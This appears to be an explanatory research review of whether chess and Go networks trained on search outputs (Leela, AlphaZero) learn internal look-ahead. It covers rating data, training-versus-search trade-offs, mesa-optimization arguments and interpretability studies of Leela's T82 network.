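AlphaZero's network did about as well on the value test as T30, an early Leela network with the same architecture. The newest Leela networks beat DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess transformer, which had learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations. (In a transformer, each square can draw on information from every other square within a single layer.) Leela's largest transformer, BT4, solved more puzzles using only its policy than DeepMind's network did using value, though the team cautioned that policy and value results are not strictly comparable.

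Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) gives ratings for the raw policies, relative to T78, the project's strongest convolutional network.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per position (billions) | Raw policy Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives BT4 an absolute rating of 2,374 ± 37 without search, citing a paper on the network's architecture. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Leela a rating of 3,444 with search, citing a computer chess list from April 2026. The 1,070-point difference is only a rough guide because the ratings come from different sets of opponents.

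The choice of opponents can change a rating by hundreds of points. Miłosz and colleagues note that DeepMind's searchless network scored 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess but 2,299 in a tournament among programs. They therefore call such networks master-level and avoid "grandmaster", a word used in the title of *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). That paper reports that BT4, playing without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. Five games against one player cannot establish grandmaster strength, and none of these networks has been tested at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments.

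### Exchanging training for search

More training can replace some of the search at play time. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off by training AlphaZero-style Hex players with different amounts of compute and giving them searches of different lengths. On a 9 × 9 board, players trained with ten times the compute needed only about a fifteenth of the compute at play time to play equally well. The trade-off held down to a search of a single node, which is in effect the raw network.

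At that rate, cutting play-time compute by a factor of 800 would take about 300 times as much training compute. This figure is extrapolated from a small game, and the rate might differ for chess or Go. Jones also found that a fixed amount of compute produces less strength on larger boards, though the decline is predictable. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the underlying pattern, in which the players' Elo rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on every board size.

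In Jones's exchange of training for search, a heavily trained network without search matches a player with less training and more search. Adding search to the heavily trained network can usually make it stronger still, so the result does not show that enough training lets a network play as well without search as with it. The result is useful for deciding how to divide compute between training and search, since training happens once while search uses compute on every move.

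### Capacity, depth and a moving target

A raw network could fall short of its search because it is too small to store what it is trained to imitate, or because it has too few layers to work through a long line of play. Even a network with enough size and depth could lag behind because its target keeps improving.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that strength increased with network size in Connect Four and Pentago. In Leela's series, BT4 is almost twice the size of BT3, has the same number of layers, and is 91 Elo stronger. Strength also depends on architecture. BT4, a transformer, beats the convolutional T78 by 270 Elo with slightly fewer parameters and about 40% less computation. The Leela team explains that a convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, so a piece in one corner needs at least seven steps to affect the opposite corner, while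 a transformer can connect them in one.

A network does not necessarily use all the capacity it has. Two of Leela's networks, T2 and T80, share an architecture, but T80 solved considerably more of the hardest puzzles, which the team attributes to reinforcement learning. T2's size therefore cannot explain why it failed puzzles that T80 solved.

Checkmate puzzles give some evidence about limited sequential depth, the number of calculations a network can carry out one after another. According to Miłosz and colleagues, BT4, which has 15 layers, solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two and 92.6% of mates in three without search, but only 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, since the network must find a mating move at every turn, but this doesn't explain the whole decline. After the first move and reply in a mate in five,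 a mate in four remains. If that remainder is as hard as an average mate-in-four puzzle, BT4 finds the first move about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2), compared with 83% for mates in four and 94% for mates in three by the same calculation.

BT4 is worse at the first move when the mate is further away, as one would expect if it ran out of layers. However, long mates may also be harder to recognise from patterns, and some failures have nothing to do with the number of layers. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned BT4 without changing its architecture, and its accuracy on mates in four rose to about 81%. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice, and fine-tuning made it the first choice in many of these. Fine-tuning did not fix any puzzle where the original network had given the correct move less than about 5% probability.

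A network can get better at puzzles while becoming a weaker player. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of BT4 on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 258 Elo.

Miłosz and colleagues had another reason to fine-tune BT4. A visit distribution is only an approximate guide for a player that will not search, and the training games come from players that did. Without search, the network makes mistakes those players would avoid, so it reaches positions that were less common in its training data. To correct for this, they trained BT4 by reinforcement learning on games it played against itself without search. The highest-rated version gained only 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo, and they warn that picking the best of many runs probably inflates the figure. The training also ran for only 2,000 steps, which may be too few to show how much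 this approach could add.

Reinforcement learning did far more for AlphaGo's policy network, which had first learned from human games. Plaat reports that the network's score when playing without search against Pachi, a Go program that does search, rose from 11% to 85%, a gain of about 660 Elo. The games and the training differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that copying a search already gives a network most of what it could learn from playing without search. AlphaGo's developers still used the weaker, human-trained network to guide their search, which suggests that the network that plays best without search is not always the best one for guiding it.

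Because the search improves along with the network that guides it, a gap would remain even if capacity and depth were unlimited. The Hex experiments isolate this effect well, because a fairly small network with 13 convolutional layers caught up with a fixed search, then fell behind again once it guided the search itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found a related pattern in KataGo, where longer searches raised the ratings of weak and strong networks by similar amounts. Improving the network therefore strengthens play both with and without search, but doesn't narrow the gap much. Training also lags behind the current search. Braun's program learns from a store of up to 20 million positions, many of them searched using earlier, weaker versions of the network. The gap can disappear only when the search has nothing left to correct, as in a game small enough for the network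 to play perfectly.

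## Does imitating search outputs push a network to look ahead internally?

Training on search outputs favours internal look-ahead only where working out future moves reduces the network's error more than any method that needs less computation. Some calculation would probably help in many chess positions, but a single forward pass can do very little of it, and learned patterns can achieve much of the same reduction in error.

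### Three claims about the pressure

The idea that imitating a search teaches a network to look ahead may mean only that the training target depends on future play. It may instead mean that the network's loss would fall if the network computed future play, or that the loss favours look-ahead even over another method that gives the same probabilities.

AlphaZero's targets depend on future play because the search derives them from positions deeper in the tree. But some targets that depend on the future can be worked out without looking ahead. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the only winning move is to take two from the pile of 3. A search would find this move by trying the moves and replies to the end of the game. A player can also find it without considering how play would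 continue, by writing the piles in binary, as 011, 100 and 101, and choosing a move that leaves an even number of ones in every column. Only the middle column has an odd number of ones, and taking two from the first pile removes its single one.

Training may fail to find a simple rule even when one exists. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp, whose best play, like Nim's, has hidden arithmetic behind it. It uses games with known answers to study the gap between strong play and perfect play. Chess has no known rule of this kind, so whether calculation would lower the loss depends on the position and on what else the network has learned.

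The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it doesn't favour look-ahead as such. A network that calculates a rook sacrifice and one that recognises it have the same loss if they give the same probabilities. But gradient descent will change their weights differently, because it strengthens whatever in each network already contributes to the right answer. A network with a crude way of following a line of play may get better at following lines, while one with good pattern detectors may refine those. The method a network ends up using can therefore depend on what it happened to learn early on.

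Some systems also train the network to predict later play, as KataGo does with the opponent's next turn, but this doesn't require the network to use the prediction when choosing the current move. Training without search targets may also push a network to look ahead. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, studies a planning network trained without tree search.

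### What a missed combination costs

An invented example gives a sense of how strong the pressure could be. Suppose that in 2% of positions the search finds a winning move by calculation and gives it a probability of 0.93, while a network that relies on patterns gives it 0.06. If the network divides the remaining probability among the other moves in the same proportions as the search, its avoidable loss in such a position is the KL divergence

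$$0.93 \ln\frac{0.93}{0.06} + 0.07 \ln\frac{0.07}{0.94} \approx 2.37 \text{ nats}$$

Averaged over all positions, the saving is 0.047 nats. This average is proportional to how often such positions occur. The last column of the table gives the expected number of these positions in an AlphaZero training step of 4,096 positions.

| Share of positions | Saving per average position (nats) | Expected number per training step |
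|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.237 | 410 |
| 2% | 0.047 | 82 |
| 0.2% | 0.0047 | 8 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.4 |

An average loss reduction of 0.047 nats may or may not be enough for training to produce look-ahead. If using weights and layers for look-ahead made the network 0.05 nats worse in the other 98% of positions, the two effects would roughly cancel. A larger network could have enough capacity to look ahead without getting worse in those positions, so the same target might lead to look-ahead in a large network but not in a small one.

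The example also overstates the pressure to look ahead, because it assumes that the network's pattern detectors don't improve. If better detectors could raise the winning move's probability from 0.06 to 0.50, the remaining loss would be 0.44 nats, or about 0.009 averaged over all positions. That would remove over 80% of the error without any look-ahead. The pressure to look ahead comes from the error that the pattern detectors leave, so it shrinks as they improve.

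The kinds of positions a network trains on depend on who plays the training games. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, write the loss as an average over positions, weighted by how often self-play reaches each one. A strong searching player avoids most positions where its opponent has a winning combination, so those positions may become rarer as training goes on. The player still has to see the combination a move earlier to avoid it, which requires the network to look one ply further ahead.

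Developers can change these weights. Soemers and colleagues tried giving every practice game equal weight whatever its length, sampling more often the positions that seemed more useful for training, and steering play towards positions where the policy and the search disagreed. Across 14 board games, early training improved a great deal in some and slightly on average. Their policies were weighted sums of board features, which cannot work out later positions, so these gains came from better use of patterns. Nobody seems to have measured whether such reweighting makes look-ahead more likely in a deep network.

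### Where patterns run out

In the rook sacrifice described earlier, the queen mates after the king captures the rook. If one black pawn moves and opens an escape square for the king, the sacrifice loses a rook. Both positions have the exposed king and the nearby queen. Suppose they are equally common, and the search target for the sacrifice is 0.93 in the first and 0.01 in the second. A network that can't distinguish them minimizes its loss by giving the sacrifice a probability of 0.47 in both, but its loss is still about 0.54 nats per position higher, on average, than if it matched the targets.

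The network could learn to check the escape square, but the sacrifice can also fail because a bishop covers the mating square, a knight can block the check, or the queen is pinned, and each of these facts matters only in combination with the others. A network that represented the position after the king captures the sacrificed piece would handle all of them with the same knowledge of how pieces move.

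Hubinger and colleagues make this argument in general form. Training tends to favour compact solutions, they suggest, and a procedure for finding good moves can be much more compact than a list of good moves for every situation. They give chess, Go and shogi as examples, since one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of their positions. They also offer a toy model, in which training has a fixed amount of effort $P$ to spend. Building a network that does an amount $x$ of its own optimization costs $f(x)$, and training spreads what is left over $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own solution. The best choice of $x$ is

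$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right]$$

Adding a unit of internal optimization improves performance as long as it uses less than $N$ units of $P$. Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and each unit of internal optimization uses 50 of it. With 10 kinds of situation ($N = 10$), the network does best with no internal optimization. With 100, it does best with 20 units, the most that $P$ allows, and it then performs twice as well in each situation as a network built only from stored solutions.

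The model assumes that every situation needs a completely separate solution, but chess positions have much in common. A detector for back-rank weaknesses is useful in millions of them, so the effective $N$ is far smaller than the number of positions. The model also needs an upper limit on $x$, as Hubinger and colleagues note, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation when it runs. For a network that chooses a move in one forward pass, that limit may matter more than anything else in the formula.

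### What repeated rounds of search add

Expert iteration strengthens the case for look-ahead, because each search starts from a network that has already learned from earlier searches. Samuel's checkers program gives the simplest version. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, describe it as an evaluation function $h$ that learns to reproduce the result of a search on $h$ itself. For a search two plies deep, repeated learning gives

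$$h_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \min_b h_k(s_{ab})$$

where $s_{ab}$ is the position after the player's move $a$ and the opponent's reply $b$. If the function learned each result perfectly, it would contain two plies of foresight after one round, four after two rounds and 20 after ten, even though no search ever went deeper than two.

Gradient descent makes small changes, so it can reach a complicated mechanism only if simpler versions are already useful. Repeated search might make these simpler versions useful. Early targets depend on captures and mates one or two plies away, and a network that represented only the opponent's most likely reply would predict those targets better. Once the network has learned to predict them, the new search corrects slightly deeper mistakes, and extending the mechanism by one ply would again lower the loss.

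But the same process also works on a table that stores one number for every position in the game and does no look-ahead of its own. Each round replaces every number with the result of a two-ply search over the current table. After ten rounds, each entry reflects play 20 plies ahead, and looking it up takes no calculation. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the online version of part of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, pointed out that a learning system with enough time and memory could store perfect chess play this way.

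No real network could hold that table. It couldn't calculate 20 plies ahead either, because 30 legal moves in each position would give about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ lines to compare. Whatever a trained network knows about play that far ahead must be mostly general judgements, such as the value of a passed pawn. Look-ahead is more plausible for the last few plies, where a judgement about the present position can be badly wrong and the number of forced replies is small.

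### The cost of searching in a fixed number of steps

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from 2022, disputes the link between compactness and search. A program's description length doesn't reflect how long it runs. Human programmers often write short programs that search, because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts the numbers in a calculation of fixed size. In the post's example, the budget might be 50 steps in sequence, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any part of this budget used to compare candidate moves can't be used to recognise good moves directly.

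The post uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. The argument is therefore much stronger against internal search than against look-ahead along one line. Comparing five moves, five replies to each and five answers to each reply involves 155 future positions, while following only the most likely line to the same depth involves three. A network that followed only one line would miss many things, but one line is often enough in forcing positions, where the opponent has one or two legal replies.

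The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes, where a network may have no shortcut and might as well search. Chess has many regularities, but also tactics that depend on exact details. One commenter expected networks to use what they have learned about good solutions to make a small search efficient. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the post's definition of search. He argued that good general problem-solvers spend little of their effort listing possible actions and much more on subproblems and analogies, so one can infer little about them from the effort that listing every action would take.

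The post is less sure about AlphaZero's policy network than about other systems. It says the network probably "still isn't doing search", but might fail in unfamiliar positions in the ways a search would, since it learned to imitate one. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a middle position on networks in general, and expects a messy mix of heuristics and some search-like abilities, but nothing as tidy as Monte Carlo tree search. This view is plausible but hard to test, because almost any finding would fit it.

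The number of layers also limits how far ahead a network can look. If a network needed one layer to work out the result of a move and another to choose the reply, Leela's 15-layer BT4 could follow at most seven plies, with one layer left for everything else. The number of layers actually needed per ply is unknown, and a network may be able to process several plies at once.

### Does the programmed search remove the need?

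Several people have argued that AlphaZero's network has little to gain from learning its own search, because AlphaZero already has one. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* suggests that a programmed search such as MCTS might reduce the benefit of a learned one, since it leaves less optimization for the network to do. It also says that a network trained to play chess well without a programmed search would plausibly have to learn something like one.

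In the comments, a critic doubted that good play requires search of either kind. The critic expected AlphaZero to remain very good without tree search, and thought a large enough network could play chess well using only a very large set of heuristics. Programs for the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II* had become strong without AlphaZero's method. A coauthor of the paper replied that the raw network was probably about as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster. The coauthor suspected that it already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. The critic thought that even if the present network did search, a larger one trained the same way might not, because it would have room for more heuristics.

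Another commenter then proposed a game designed to defeat heuristics. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with a random-looking one. After ten turns, the first player wins if the string's first binary digit is 1. No feature of the current string indicates who is winning, so a player has to try out the possible sequences of moves, and there are 1,024 of them from the start. The critic accepted the example but said the claim about heuristics concerned realistic tasks, and admitted having no definition of "realistic".

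The scrambling game also shows a possibility that both sides overlooked: pattern matching can fail without the network learning to look ahead instead, so the errors remain. Finding the right first move requires running SHA-256 about 2,000 times, which is more computation than a forward pass can do, so a policy network would probably play badly whatever method it used. Errors of this kind may account for some of the difference of more than 1,000 Elo between raw networks and the same networks with search.

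AlphaZero's loss measures the network's probabilities before the search corrects them, so the network has an incentive to look ahead even though the system already includes a programmed search. In the invented example, the search finds the winning combination and AlphaZero plays it, but the network still incurs the full loss of 2.37 nats. Because the search supplies the training target, it increases the network's error in exactly the positions where calculation matters. In a separate online discussion, a commenter suspected that AlphaGo's network did no search of its own, because the programmed search seemed to leave it no incentive to. This would be right if training scored only the whole system's final choice.

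The same commenter thought a value network was more likely to search internally, since it has to predict the result of a game between two searching players. AlphaZero's policy and value outputs share layers, so anything those layers learned about future moves to predict results would also be available for choosing a move.

The programmed search can still reduce the network's look-ahead indirectly. It runs the network hundreds of times per move, so developers have a reason to keep the network small and fast, and a small network has less room for calculation. Developers also judge a network mainly by how well the whole program plays, so if two designs give equally strong programs, they have little reason to prefer the one that calculates further ahead in a single pass. Both pressures act through developers' choice of design. Within one training run, the loss is the same whether or not the search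 will be used at play time.

### Absorbing a step-by-step calculation

Tsilivis and colleagues studied what networks learn when training makes them produce the result of a long calculation in fewer steps. They call this internalization. A network with weights $\theta$ computes a function $h_\theta$, and a slower procedure $P$ uses the network, perhaps many times, to produce its own answers. A network with new weights $\theta'$ internalizes the procedure if it runs faster than $P$ and

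$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

AlphaGo Zero is one of their examples. The slow procedure plays a game from the given position, searching at every move, and returns the winner and the move probabilities from the first search. A network that internalized this procedure would give both in one pass. Exact agreement on every input is too much to expect in practice, so they also give a looser definition, which requires the network's average loss on a stated distribution of inputs to be within a small margin of the procedure's.

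Both definitions concern only outputs and running time, so a network could completely internalize a search in this sense without representing any future moves.

The experiments used a much simpler procedure than tree search: running a semiautomaton, which is a set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and an input. Most of the experiments used counters, which add each input to a running total and keep the remainder after division by a number $n$. For example, a counter with $n = 7$ in state 3 moves to state 1 after an input of 5, because 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. The task was to give the final state after 15, 20 or 25 inputs.

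The team trained small transformers in three ways. Some were trained on only the inputs and the final state. Others learned to write out every intermediate state before the answer (chain-of-thought). The rest started with the full chain, then were trained on examples that left out more and more intermediate states until the network had to answer immediately. Each method had 30 runs, and a run succeeded if the network got more than 95% of new sequences right.

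Networks that wrote out the chain of steps succeeded, while those trained only on final states failed. Gradually removing the chain often produced networks that answered correctly and directly, even though they had only four layers for up to 25 steps of calculation. Some runs succeeded with a single layer.

A one-layer network can't carry out 25 steps one after another, but it can still get a counter's result by adding the inputs in any order and taking the remainder at the end. A parallel calculation like this, which gives the same answer as the sequence of steps, is called a shortcut. Shortcuts exist for every semiautomaton, even when the order of inputs matters, and the number of layers they require grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

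Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether extra layers would help by comparing networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers on the counter with $n = 7$ over 25 steps. They matched the networks at roughly 5, 12 or 20 million parameters, so those with fewer layers had wider ones. Widening the layers raised the success rate more than adding layers did, and the 25-layer networks did poorly even though they had one layer for each step. The networks seem to have spread the calculation across the width of a few layers instead of doing it in order from the first layer to the last.

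Counters whose $n$ is prime were the hardest to internalize. A counter with $n = 12$ can be split into two counters, with $n = 3$ and $n = 4$, that run in parallel and together determine the answer, but counters with $n = 11$ or $n = 13$ can't be split this way. This fits the team's conjecture that training finds solutions that break up into parallel parts.

The shortcuts often failed on unusual inputs. The total of 25 random inputs from 0 to 6 can be anywhere from 0 to 150, but it is between 55 and 95 about 95% of the time, so a network can do well in ordinary tests by handling the common totals. When the researchers drew inputs that shifted the total, networks that answered immediately succeeded far less often than those that wrote out the chain. Accuracy on these inputs fell step by step as training removed more of the chain. Extra layers helped for $n = 2$ but not for $n = 3$ or $n =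 5$.

### From chains of thought to tree search

These results apply only partly to AlphaZero. Tsilivis and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero in their terms but run no experiments on it or on any other tree search. A counter follows one path to an exact answer, while a chess search compares branching lines and returns an estimate. Simple addition also has an unusually good shortcut. There may be no comparable shortcut for a combination in which a check drives the king onto a particular square, because the later moves are possible only after the earlier ones.

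The training also differs, because the successful networks saw every intermediate state before the researchers began to remove them, whereas AlphaZero's examples never include the contents of the tree. In this respect AlphaZero resembles the networks that saw only final answers and failed. Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a parity (whether a hidden selection of binary digits contains an odd number of ones) if its training begins with the intermediate results. Learning a parity from final answers alone is computationally hard. The columns in Nim are also parities, so a network given only the winning moves might have trouble finding the trick.

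AlphaZero has a substitute for the missing steps. Its targets become harder gradually, since a new network can learn about positions near the end of the game before the search can judge earlier ones correctly. The network also trains on later positions in the same game, so it learns what to do after a rook sacrifice. But to use that knowledge one move earlier, it would have to form some representation of the later position partway through a forward pass. Researchers have examined the internals of Leela's networks to find out whether they do this.

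Because width is an advantage, a chess network might process several plies in parallel. Researchers might then find no layer that handles the first move followed by another that handles the reply, but the network could still be looking ahead.

The loss of accuracy on unusual inputs probably carries over more easily, because it requires only that a network has learned to match a slow procedure on a limited range of examples. AlphaZero's network is trained to match the search only on positions from its own games. Without search, the network might therefore handle a familiar type of sacrifice well but misjudge the same idea in a composed problem with an odd arrangement of pieces. In the counter experiments, training on a mixture of long and short chains reduced this weakness. The resulting networks could answer immediately when told to, and they did better on unusual inputs when allowed to write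 out every step. AlphaZero can similarly run its search on an unfamiliar position.

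## What have researchers found inside a chess network trained on search outputs?

In difficult tactical puzzles, T82, one of Leela's transformer networks, represents the move it would play after the opponent's reply and uses this to choose its current move. In some puzzles, though, its middle layers favour the winning move and its output does not, even where a search would have put nearly all its visits on that move.

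### A network that learned from another network's searches

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied T82's policy without any search. The Leela project had trained T82 by supervised learning on search results from an earlier network. T82 is an unusually clean case of imitation because it never guided the searches it learned from. Nobody had trained it to demonstrate look-ahead.

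T82 has about 100 million parameters in 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. For each of the 64 squares, it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the square's activations, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads, components that copy information from one square to another. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activations of the move's starting and destination squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that T82 might also store information about future moves on the starting and destination squares of those moves, so they looked there.

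They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They kept those in which T82 gave each of the player's moves in that line a probability of at least 50% and a tiny network of 390,000 parameters gave none of them more than 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook mates on h4.

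This selection makes look-ahead easier to find if it exists, but it doesn't show how often T82 looks ahead in ordinary positions. It also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, compared with 47% before the filtering.

### Three kinds of evidence

Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle position slightly, for example by adding a pawn or moving a piece. They chose alterations that made T82 much less likely to pick the original winning move but hardly affected the tiny network, so that simple pattern detectors would miss the difference. They then used activation patching, running T82 on the original position but replacing the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If this lowers the probability of the winning move, T82 was using information stored on that square.

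In the knight sacrifice position, patching had the largest effect on h6, the altered square, in the early layers. In the middle layers, the effect was largest on h4, where the rook gives mate two plies after the knight's move, and in the late layers it was largest on g6, where the knight lands.

The same pattern held on average. The researchers measured each effect in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's follow-up move, the third ply of the line, lowered the log-odds by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

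The second kind of evidence is about how this information moves between squares. An attention head in T82 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), the weight that carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square is often large. Setting this weight to zero lowered the winning move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting all the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

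Other heads have weights that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the type of piece that makes the follow-up from reading that move's landing square. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. This is the best evidence that T82 computes what a piece could do after a future move, using the same knowledge of piece movement that it applies to the present board.

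Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe identified the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of T82 with random weights reached only 15%, so the first probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

All these effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, L12H12's single weight mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. Part of what Jenner and colleagues found may therefore be a mechanism for handling sacrifices. They do not claim to know the algorithm T82 uses, and they followed only one line of play per puzzle.

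### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the landing square of the fifth ply, the player's third move, affected T82's choice in most types of puzzle. Patching the landing square of the seventh ply had a small effect, and a probe could identify that square only slightly better in T82 than in a random network. T82 therefore seems to look ahead about seven plies at most.

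The effect of a future move depended heavily on which squares the earlier moves went to. It was strongest when the player moved to a square, the opponent captured there, and the player's next move went to a different square. This held for the third and fifth plies, and less clearly for the seventh, which suggests that T82 reuses one mechanism at several distances. In some puzzles, L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth ply to the first. Since a single layer can pass on information about both the third and fifth plies, T82 does not seem to need a separate layer for each step of the line.

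The role of the opponent's moves is less clear. A probe could decode them from T82's activations, but patching activations on the squares where they landed had little direct effect unless one of the player's moves landed there too. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the best reply does not make the first move look worse.

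To test whether T82 considers more than one line, Cruz searched some four million puzzles for positions with two plausible first moves. T82 had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and in each line it had to give at least 70% to one reply and at least 70% to one follow-up. Only about 600 puzzles met these and other conditions. Patching the square where one line's follow-up lands often raised the probability of the other line's first move. T82 therefore seems to represent and use both lines.

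This is weak evidence for internal search. Move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one candidate raises the probability of its rival. The attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information within each line of play, not between lines. The network would produce the same result if it looked ahead along each line separately and compared the first moves only when it turned their scores into probabilities. The effects were also small, and some puzzle types had fewer than 50 examples.

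Cruz acknowledges that the methods cannot settle whether T82 plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. A detector for a familiar mating pattern would also need information from the square where the mate happens. The piece-movement heads are some evidence against a purely stored pattern, but nobody has traced the full calculation from the first move through the reply to the follow-up.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

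Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which T82 does not play the move that its apparent look-ahead supports.

The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. To read the policy after layer 10, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed what remained to the policy head. In one mate-in-two puzzle, captures ranked highest after the early layers, and a queen check that loses the queen ranked highest after layers 9 and 10. After layer 12, the policy gave 52% to a quiet rook move. The network's final output gave 88% to the correct move, a knight sacrifice.

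Sandmann and colleagues also had the policies from different layers play each other. The Elo rating rose from 993 after layer 5 to only 1,117 after layer 11, then to 1,670 after layer 13, the penultimate layer. The final layer added about 600 Elo, bringing the rating to 2,268 at the output.

In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, at least one intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the output did not. They selected 8,648 of these with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required T82 to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct first move was on the board, which limited the set to combinations that T82 could finish despite not choosing the first move. They compared these puzzles with 23,601 that T82 solved.

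About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and 77% of the correct moves are checks. In 68% of cases, T82 played a quiet move instead. Nearly half the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

An intermediate layer could rank the right move first for a shallow reason, such as a general preference for checks, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By their measure, information on the square where the follow-up move lands affected the output in 86% of the puzzles they could test.

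Researchers also checked whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles that showed this effect and where the penultimate layer ranked the correct move first, they cut the single look-ahead weight in L12H12. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other weights in the head. Cutting a second head's look-ahead weight as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are minimums, since the same information may reach the first move by other routes. For the many remaining puzzles, nobody has shown that the intermediate layers needed look-ahead to find the solution.

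### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. To test this, they calculated how the moves favoured by each layer would change four terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation formula, covering the safety of each king and the threats made by each side. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

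They next changed T82's activations while it ran, a method called steering. Using ordinary positions from computer games, they calculated the direction in the activations that would make its policy favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations on every square in the opposite direction after layer 13. With this change, T82 solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength of the push.

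On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random pushes helped much less. With the best setting, T82 solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, but no longer solved 129 others.

Steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than uncover a solution that some layer already ranked first. Puzzles usually reward attacking moves, so a general push towards attack would help with many of them. But another result supports a late override. When the researchers steered at layer 2, the recovered puzzles followed almost the same course through the middle layers as without steering, and about three-quarters of the improvement appeared in the final layer.

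### What the search would have taught

A search that is too short can also miss a sacrifice. If that happened in the forgotten puzzles, the error would be in the training target, and T82 would be matching it correctly when it preferred a safer move.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the training target for every forgotten and solved puzzle. They ran Leela's self-play search with the settings used to generate T82's training data. These settings flatten the policy network's probabilities before the search uses them as priors, and add a little noise at the root. They also give every untried root move the value of a certain win, so the search tries each one at least once. The search stops when further visits barely change the visit distribution, which took a median of 861 visits in the forgotten puzzles.

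On average, the winning move received 93.1% of the visits. It was the most-visited move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles and had the highest Q-value in 99.5%, so a longer search would have concentrated the target on it even more. The target missed the solution in only 49 puzzles. In most of those, the value head wrongly rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search soon switched to other moves.

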